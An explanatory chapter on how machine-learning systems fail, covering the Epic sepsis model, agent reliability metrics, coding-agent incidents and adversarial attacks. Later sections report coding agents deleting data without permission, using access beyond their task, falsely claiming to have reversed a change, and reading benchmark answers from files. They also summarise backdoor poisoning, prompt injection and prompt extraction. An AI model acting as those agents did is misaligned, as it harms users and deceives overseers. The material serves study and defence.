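A training target can also fail to match the designer's goal by treating all mistakes alike. Jain's *Structured Error Analysis*, a 2026 guide for telecom engineers, gives the example of a model that predicts equipment faults. A standard loss counts a missed fault and a false alarm equally, though the first can take down part of a network and the second only wastes a site visit. Jain advises teams to state the goal in plain language before training and then ask whether the loss rewards it.

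### A change in the patients

Distribution shift can make a test score misleading even when the target is right. The simplest kind is a change in how common the illness is, as when the sepsis alert moved to a ward with fewer cases. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients who are ill, $s$ the alert's recall (which doctors call sensitivity) and $c$ its specificity, the share of healthy patients for whom it stays silent. Then

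$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If 10% of patients are ill, the model gives 90 true alerts and 90 false ones per 1,000 patients, so its precision is 50%. If only 1% are ill, it gives 9 true alerts and 99 false ones, and precision drops to about 8%. To restore precision to 50% without missing more cases, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9%.

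The second version of Epic's sepsis model shows the same effect in hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, researchers set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
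| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be correct.

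The share of ill patients cannot explain why the AUC varied, because the AUC compares one sick patient with one healthy patient, however many there are of each. The kinds of patients also differed. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large specialist centres, where patients tended to stay longer and develop sepsis later. The first version of the model had a similar weakness, doing worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

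The thresholds matter for anyone who installs such a model. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases in Michigan, while Emory could set its threshold at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's setting. All four health systems had already tuned the model to their own past patients.

### Shortcuts

Sometimes a model gets the right answers from a clue that will be missing in use, which researchers call shortcut learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a neural network for diagnosing skin cancer that Winkler and colleagues examined in 2019. The network relied strongly on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous.

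Doctors' ink marks do predict cancer in such images. The doctor who drew the mark had examined the patient and may have known things the photograph does not show. A model therefore needs to use the ink to get the best test score. But in a clinic, the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis, so it will see lesions that nobody has marked yet.

Held-out images from the same clinics contain the same ink, so a model can score well on the ordinary test by using the ink as a shortcut. A better test would compare the model's predictions on photographs of the same lesion with and without ink.

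### Models that tie on the test

Any model trained for accuracy on the inked images is likely to learn the same flaw. D'Amour and colleagues focus more on cases where sound and poor models fit the training data equally well, so that one training run can produce a sound model and another a poor one with the same test score.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose every patient has two temperature readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which always agree in the training data, and the correct output is $y = x_1$. A model of the form $f = wx_1 + (1-w)x_2$ then makes no errors on the test, whatever the value of $w$. At a new hospital, the second thermometer is broken and its readings have nothing to do with the first. If both readings have been rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error becomes

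$$E[(f-y)^2] = (1-w)^2\,E[(x_2-x_1)^2] = 2(1-w)^2$$

A model with $w = 1$ is still perfect. With $w = 0$ the error is 2, twice what the hospital would get by guessing the average every time. Both models fit the original data equally well, so $w$ may depend on the arbitrary values training started from.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline "underspecified" when it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. They examined pipelines for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, the number that determines a program's random steps. In all four areas, the models scored about the same on the ordinary test but performed differently on tests of how they handle particular changes.

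Training the same model several times can help an engineer tell the two problems apart. If every run fails in the same way, the data probably contain a shortcut, but if the runs fail differently, the pipeline is underspecified. Removing the ink to fix a shortcut discards useful information and will probably lower the test score, whereas a team can address underspecification by picking the best of several tied models, without necessarily losing accuracy.

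To choose between tied models, D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test:

- *Stratified tests* measure performance separately for each group. In Jain's invented example, a fault detector is right 94% of the time nationally, 97% at urban sites and 61% at rural ones. Those figures fit together if about 8% of the sites are rural.
- *Shifted tests* change the whole test set in a chosen way, for instance by adding noise to the images or taking them with a different instrument.
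- *Contrastive tests* change one thing about a single case and check whether the output responds as it should.

All three depend on somebody thinking of the right group or change beforehand, so an engineer who has never noticed the ink won't test for it.

### Leakage

Data leakage has misled researchers in many fields. In 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, counted 294 affected papers in 17 scientific fields. They relied on errors that other researchers had already reported, so the true number is probably higher.

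Leaks come from test cases that slip into the training data, and also from inputs that staff fill in only after the event. Jain mentions a diagnostic code that technicians enter after confirming a fault. A model that uses the code can "predict" the fault almost perfectly on past data, but the field is empty when an engineer needs the prediction. Jain recommends treating an unexpectedly excellent score as a sign of a bug, and checking when each input becomes available.

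### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model had problems with both its prediction target and data leakage. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic released it in 2018 and reported its AUC as 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an independent test of a sepsis-prediction model. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. It set off alerts in 6,971 stays and still missed 1,709, or two-thirds, of the sepsis cases.

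An alert helps most when staff have not yet acted. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had gone without timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures to two choices in the model's development. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors had noticed, at about the time they noticed it. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, but did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

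In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the model's performance depended on doctors' own actions. They scored the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time removing more of the predictions that came late in the stay.

| Predictions included | AUC | Recall | Precision |
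|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues counted antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs of treatment. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers excluded predictions made after treatment began, the model ranked patients slightly worse than a coin toss would. They think its data partly encode what clinicians already suspect, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model also had less information about each patient before treatment began, which may account for some of the drop in performance.

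Staff often ignored the alerts. At one large health system, they acknowledged only 13% in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary.

Epic released the second version in 2022. It replaces logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines signs of infection with failing organs. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients.

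The multicentre study ran both versions on the same patients. The old version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version did better at every site and every threshold. The new version still did fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when it had to predict sepsis before the first sign that a clinician had recognised it.

Without a blood count, the model cannot give reliable scores in a patient's first hour, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. In Michigan, they were 30% of all sepsis cases.

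Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of a sepsis prediction model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The number of sepsis cases depended heavily on the definition. There were 5,832 under Sepsis-3 (AUC 0.89), 3,881 under the definition used for public health surveillance (AUC 0.85) and 2,366 under the one used for hospital quality reports (AUC 0.94).

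They also repeated Kamran and colleagues' check. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when they kept only the predictions made before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate test. The new version thus seems to depend much less on doctors' actions, though perhaps it still depends on some of them.

The overall AUC of 0.89 also overstates how well the model performs. About 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below a very sick patient. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis, the AUC was 0.75.

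A model with middling accuracy can still help if it makes staff act sooner. In a randomised study at one emergency department in 2019, staff saw a sepsis model's alerts for 285 patients but not for another 313. The first group got antibiotics faster, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*.

Evidence about deaths is weaker. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) examined 14,254 hospital stays after one health system turned on the alerts. Mortality was 1.21%, compared with an expected 1.82%. But the expected figure came from models trained on earlier patients, so a change in the patients or their care could explain some or all of the difference.

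By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

### Feedback loops

A hospital can spoil its training data by treating the patients its model flags, as the last section described. Alerts can also distort a test in the opposite direction. The multicentre study counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt the doctor to order both. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the false alarm is then recorded as a correct prediction.

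Suppose 130 of 1,000 alerts are correct, and the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 50 more of the flagged patients. The records will then show 180 correct alerts, and precision will seem to have risen from 13% to 18%.

The researchers raised this possibility and found no increase in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived. This is only partly reassuring, because all four health systems had already been using the old version's alerts, which could have distorted the earlier records in the same way. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff.

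Reducing the number of alerts can also worsen the model's performance. The multicentre study recommends silencing repeat alerts, and found that an eight-hour pause would greatly reduce their number. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated the same pause at another health system, and the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when each prediction was counted separately. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the pause that follows can block a correct alert.

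### What larger models and broader data have changed

Broader training data have made image models much better at handling some kinds of distribution shift. In 2021, OpenAI compared CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, with an older network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both recognised 76% of ImageNet's test images. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, CLIP recognised 72% and the older network 33%.

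It is harder to tell whether such models cope with new conditions or have just seen more conditions in training. Li and colleagues studied this in 2025 with a test called LAION-C. They argue that images from the internet already include plenty of blur and compression, so older tests that add these effects no longer measure how models respond to unfamiliar conditions. They invented six distortions that internet images are unlikely to contain. These were difficult for current models, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

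The sepsis studies of 2026 also show progress, but Epic changed the type of model, the target and the inputs together, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Local training may matter less than it seems. At the hospitals that simulated the eight-hour pause, the general version had an AUC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays, which was within the range of the four health systems that had tuned theirs. Performance still varies both between and within hospitals. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

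More data can reduce underspecification if it includes cases where the competing models make different predictions, such as patients whose two thermometers disagree. Adding more patients whose readings always match would not help choose between the models.

Training on more data does not correct a wrong target. With more records, an algorithm that predicts health costs would learn more precisely how much less hospitals spend on Black patients. Larger training sets also make leakage harder to rule out, especially when a provider keeps them private, so nobody else can check them for overlap with a test set.

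## How do AI agents fail when they act on real systems?

A wrong score from the sepsis alert harms nobody until a nurse or doctor acts on it. An agent can issue a refund, change a booking or run a command on a live server before anyone has looked at its work, so the same error rate does more damage.

Errors also build up over the steps of a task. If each step succeeds independently with probability $q$ and any error spoils the result, an agent completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. At 99% per step, this gives 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. Most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed took at most ten steps before a person intervened, which limits the buildup of errors.

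Real agents can do better than the formula predicts, because they sometimes correct their own mistakes. A coding agent can rewrite a faulty line after a test fails. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

However, an agent cannot undo some steps, such as sending an email or deleting a database that has no backup. An agent that does irreversible harm in one task out of 1,000 will probably do none in a test of 100 tasks, but it has a 63% chance of doing such harm at least once in 1,000 tasks.

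### Four dimensions of reliability

Tests of agents usually report the share of tasks an agent completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this figure leaves out much of what users need to know. It counts a formatting slip and a deleted file equally, and it does not show whether the agent would succeed if it repeated the task.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial machinery. These engineers set limits on rare disasters as well as on average performance. The US aviation regulator, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. The researchers used this practice to derive four dimensions and twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

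| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time it does a task? | Success or failure, the kinds of action, their order, and the cost |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Accuracy after tool failures, format changes and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
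| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

They leave out deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

**Consistency.** To measure whether an agent's results vary, the researchers run each task several times. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the success rate on task $t$, the variance of the results is $\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)$. It reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the agent succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency compares the actual variance with this maximum and averages over the $T$ tasks:

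$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)}{1/4}\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

A task with four successes in five runs scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and one with three successes scores 0.04. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails.

Suppose two customer-service agents each complete 80% of requests. The first always completes the same 80% and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1 and the company can learn which requests to send to its staff. The second has an 80% chance of completing any given request, so its consistency is 0.36 and the company cannot predict which customers will get a wrong answer. High consistency is not always a benefit, though, since a brainstorming tool that always gives the same ideas is of little use.

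**Robustness.** The researchers divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, and cap the result at 1. If an agent completes 80% of tasks normally and 68% after someone rewords the instructions, its score is 0.85.

**Predictability.** Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches actual success. The researchers sort $N$ results into groups by confidence. For each group $b$, with $n_b$ results, they compare the average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with the success rate $\bar{y}_b$:

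$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert$$

For instance, an agent might report 90% confidence on 60 tasks and complete 75% of them, and report 60% confidence on another 40 and complete 50%. Its calibration would be $1 - (0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.10) = 0.87$.

A perfectly calibrated agent can still leave its user unable to tell which results to check. This happens, for example, if it reports 70% confidence on every task and completes 70% of them. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it completed from those it failed. It is the chance that the agent reported more confidence on a completed task than on a failed one, the same calculation as the AUC of the sepsis alert. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success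 counts as 1 and failure as 0.

**Safety.** A language model reads the record of each task and marks any broken rules as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0) in severity. The safety score is

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of their overall measure of reliability because an average could hide rare disasters, but the safety score itself can hide them too. An agent that does severe harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks, so a buyer needs to see frequency and severity separately.

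### What 24 months of progress changed

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task from two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

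Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, improved only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The individual results were uneven:

- Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.
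- Most agents coped well when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning caused more trouble.
- Newer models were better calibrated. On GAIA, however, some of the newest were worse at separating their successes from their failures.
- Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The overall score may understate the progress. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, gives the figures behind the score. The table compares the agent ranked highest for overall reliability with the least accurate agent.

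| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Robustness was already near its maximum, which limits the average gain. Predictability nearly doubled, but part of that increase comes from higher accuracy. An agent that completes a share $a$ of its tasks and always reports confidence $a$ has a Brier score of $1 - a(1-a)$, which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%.

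Weak agents can also score high on outcome consistency, because repeated failure counts as consistent. The least accurate agent scores 0.80. The five agents that complete between 44% and 53% of tasks score 0.55 to 0.73, and the four that complete more than 74% score 0.81 to 0.87. Consistency has therefore improved among agents that can do a good part of the work, but it is still far below what an unattended system needs. An agent would score 0.85 if it failed one run in five on about a quarter of its tasks and gave the same result every time on the others.

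The study has other limits. It tests one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step) per benchmark, and another could produce different results. The researchers turned off the random choice of words where possible, so agents in ordinary use may vary more.

Before the final version, the researchers also found that agents tested on GAIA could read the correct answers in a stored file, infer the benchmark's name from file paths, and look up answers on websites that host copies of the test. They closed all three leaks and corrected the consistency formula, which had given a score of 0 to every task with mixed results.

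The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The dashboard still listed the same 15 models in late November 2026, so it provides no evidence about later models.

### Is reliability just high accuracy?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. On the dashboard, for example, two agents each complete about 50% of tasks, but one has an outcome consistency of 0.67 and the other 0.55. Some critics would say that reliability still doesn't need to be measured separately because enough capability will bring it about, since a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

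Evidence from newer models gives the critics some support. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of one problem. The researchers, who work at Google, collected six answers to every question and calculated the chance that four of the six, picked at random, would all be right. With $c$ right answers, this is

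$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

Five right answers out of six is a success rate of 83%, but gives only a one-in-three chance of four right answers in a row. Multiplying this chance across the four versions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. This stricter measure also widened small gaps between models. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 7 percentage points on single tries (97.8% against 91.2%) and by 29 points on the stricter measure (92.4% against 63.0%).

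If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Trying again can help with the questions a model sometimes gets right, but probably not with those it always gets wrong.

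Ranking the 18 models by single-try accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the stricter measure. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra both had 96.8% accuracy, and the difference between their stricter scores, 85.8% and 83.4%, is within the margin of error. On these questions, more accurate models were also more consistent, as the critics would expect. But a model's accuracy has to be very close to 100% before it gets a whole family right nearly every time.

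These rates do not apply to everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. The models also gave single answers without tools, so the test measures only parts of an agent's work.

### What goes wrong with coding agents

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied what happened to people who used coding agents for ordinary work rather than the prepared tasks in benchmarks. They collected 16,586 reports from the public pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code, on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. They used three language models to narrow these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures, meaning unintended harm during normal use.

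Al Hasan and Biswas used 185 research papers to sort the failures into 33 types of risk. These were the most common types. One incident can belong to several types, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or limit | 221 | 40% |
| Deleting data, code or system files without permission | 134 | 24% |
| Getting around access controls | 100 | 18% |
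| Losing track of earlier instructions or the state of the project | 89 | 16% |
| Reporting an action without evidence of having done it | 86 | 16% |

In September 2025, a developer told an agent to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely reported that it had reversed the change. It also added a library without checking that it would run on the developer's servers, which crashed the live system.

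Other failures stay hidden for months. One agent set up a $375-a-month database for a small development dataset. The developer found out half a year later, from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

Reviewers rated 326 of the 547 incidents (60%) high or critical in severity. "Critical" means immediate and irreversible harm, while "high" means severe damage that people can repair with a lot of manual work. Data loss occurred in 170 incidents. More than 65% of the incidents happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems.

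Researchers had largely missed these problems. None of the 185 papers dealt with unauthorised deletion. Six dealt with agents inventing the names of software packages, which was the problem in only one of the 547 incidents.

The percentages are based on failures that people chose to report publicly, so they are little help in estimating how often agents fail. Severe cases are probably over-represented, because a developer who has lost a database is more likely to file a report than one who has lost ten minutes. Failures that nobody noticed are missing. The study also has no count of successful sessions, so it is unclear whether bug fixing and configuration are more dangerous than other work, because both change a running system, or whether developers use agents for them more often.

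### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. About 30 hours later, its founder, Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, replied with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

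Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before they reach customers. When its login details did not match, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The deletion required an access token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway's API immediately deleted the volume, which contained the live database, without asking for confirmation.

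On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

PocketOS was using an expensive flagship model, and Crane says that Cursor's instructions and the project's rules prohibited this kind of action. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any mistake. The request the agent sent to Railway is better evidence of what happened.

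The two accounts differ on several points.

| Point | Crane, before the recovery | Abdelwahab, for Railway, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens | Every token gives full access | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | The deletion removed them with the volume | They only looked unavailable on screen, and Railway also keeps copies elsewhere |
| Data | Three months of records are gone | Railway has recovered everything |

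Crane has since confirmed the recovery too, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Both parties have a stake in who is blamed, but they agree that the token had more permissions than its task required and that the interface deleted the volume immediately.

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company has now added the same delay to its API. This protects customers even if another agent ignores its instructions. Crane similarly argues that a written instruction to a model is only advice, and that the systems an agent connects to have to enforce the limits.

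### Teams of agents

A second agent that checked the first one's requests might have stopped the deletion. Developers often divide work in this way, with one agent to plan, another to write code and a third to review it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied how such teams go wrong. They worked out a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 records of agents at work, then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems. The failures fall into three groups:

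- *System design:* agents depart from the task or their assigned role, repeat finished steps, or do not recognise when to stop.
- *Coordination:* agents ignore one another's messages or fail to pass on what they know. In one case, an agent had information about the right format for a username but did not give it to the agent in charge, which kept failing to log in.
- *Verification:* agents finish too early or check the wrong thing. A team that wrote a chess program checked that the code would compile, but not that it followed the rules of chess.

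Clearer roles and extra checks improved results in some tests, but many failures remained. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current agent teams probably fail less often.

A reviewer catches more errors when it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. If an agent gets 20% of tasks wrong and a reviewer catches half of those errors, the final error rate is 10%. If both fail on the same tasks, the reviewer catches almost nothing. A reviewer that uses another company's model may still share the agent's mistakes. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from three companies, and on one spatial puzzle, 15 of them failed on the same version of the question, while the other three versions caused few errors.

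## How do attackers make AI systems fail?

Accidental failures depend on which inputs a system happens to receive. Few users would come across the difficult version of Kelly and colleagues' spatial puzzle by chance, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

A low average error therefore gives little protection against someone who searches for the worst case. Suppose a sepsis model adds up 100 rescaled inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and every input can be wrong by 0.2. Random errors mostly cancel out, and typically shift the weighted sum by $0.1 \times 0.2 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.2$. An attacker can choose the direction of each error so that they all push the same way, which shifts the sum by $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 100 = 2$. For a patient whose risk score should be 20%, a downward shift gives

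$$p_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.59}} \approx 17\% \qquad p_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{3.39}} \approx 3\%$$

If the alert threshold is 10%, the random errors leave the alert on but the attacker's changes switch it off, even though no single input has moved by more than 0.2. The attacker's version is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and deliberately to make a model get it wrong.

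An ordinary test estimates the average of the loss $\ell(f(x), y)$. Under attack, the quantity that matters is

$$E\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

where $A(x)$ contains every input that the attacker could put in place of $x$.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 250 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 92\%$. An attacker who learns from failed attempts will need fewer.

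### Learn, do and reveal

Gaston's division into attacks that make a model learn, do or reveal the wrong thing is easy to remember, but coarse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a finer one. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The two schemes fit together roughly like this:

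| The model is made to | Attacks in the NIST taxonomy | Stage | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the wrong thing | Poisoning of data or of the model | Training | Control of some training data, the model's parameters or its code |
| Do the wrong thing | Adversarial examples, prompt injection | Use | A way to change the inputs, or the material an agent reads |
| Reveal the wrong thing | Extraction of training data, prompts or the model | Use | Often only the ability to send queries |

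NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goal as well as by the stage at which they occur. The attacker may want to stop the system working, corrupt its output or obtain private information. For systems that generate text or images, NIST adds misuse, in which users get around the limits on harmful output.

The separation is useful because one attack can belong in more than one row of the table. A prompt injection that makes an agent email private files to a stranger makes it both do and reveal the wrong thing. Other attacks fit none of the rows well, such as sending inputs that take a model unusually long to process, which makes the service slow and expensive even if every answer is correct.

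### Poisoning

Language models learn from text on the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because they don't contain the trigger.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison. At 0.1%, an attacker targeting a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) would need 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

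In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, designed to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

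The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already means noticeably degraded text, and the successful backdoors produced rises of more than 200.

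Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The study does not establish whether 250 documents could compromise a commercial model, because leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters and gibberish is a fairly harmless result. In a separate experiment, a backdoor switched the output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. But developers can no longer assume that a huge training set will make a few poisoned documents harmless.

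### Extraction

A model can reveal information about its training data. An attacker who queries a hospital's model may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and so whether that person was a patient there. NIST calls this membership inference.

Language models can also repeat text they have memorised. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models revealed details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though the models sometimes attached these details to the wrong person. Larger models tend to memorise more, and attackers usually recover more when they already know part of the text.

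Attackers also target the instructions that a company gives its model, which may contain commercial secrets. In one set of experiments that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of these hidden prompts for certain combinations of models and data. Other researchers used queries to work out previously unknown dimensions of commercial language models and one layer of their weights.

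These results come from older models, so the rates may differ today. A cautious designer would still keep passwords out of prompts and block an agent from records its user has no right to see.

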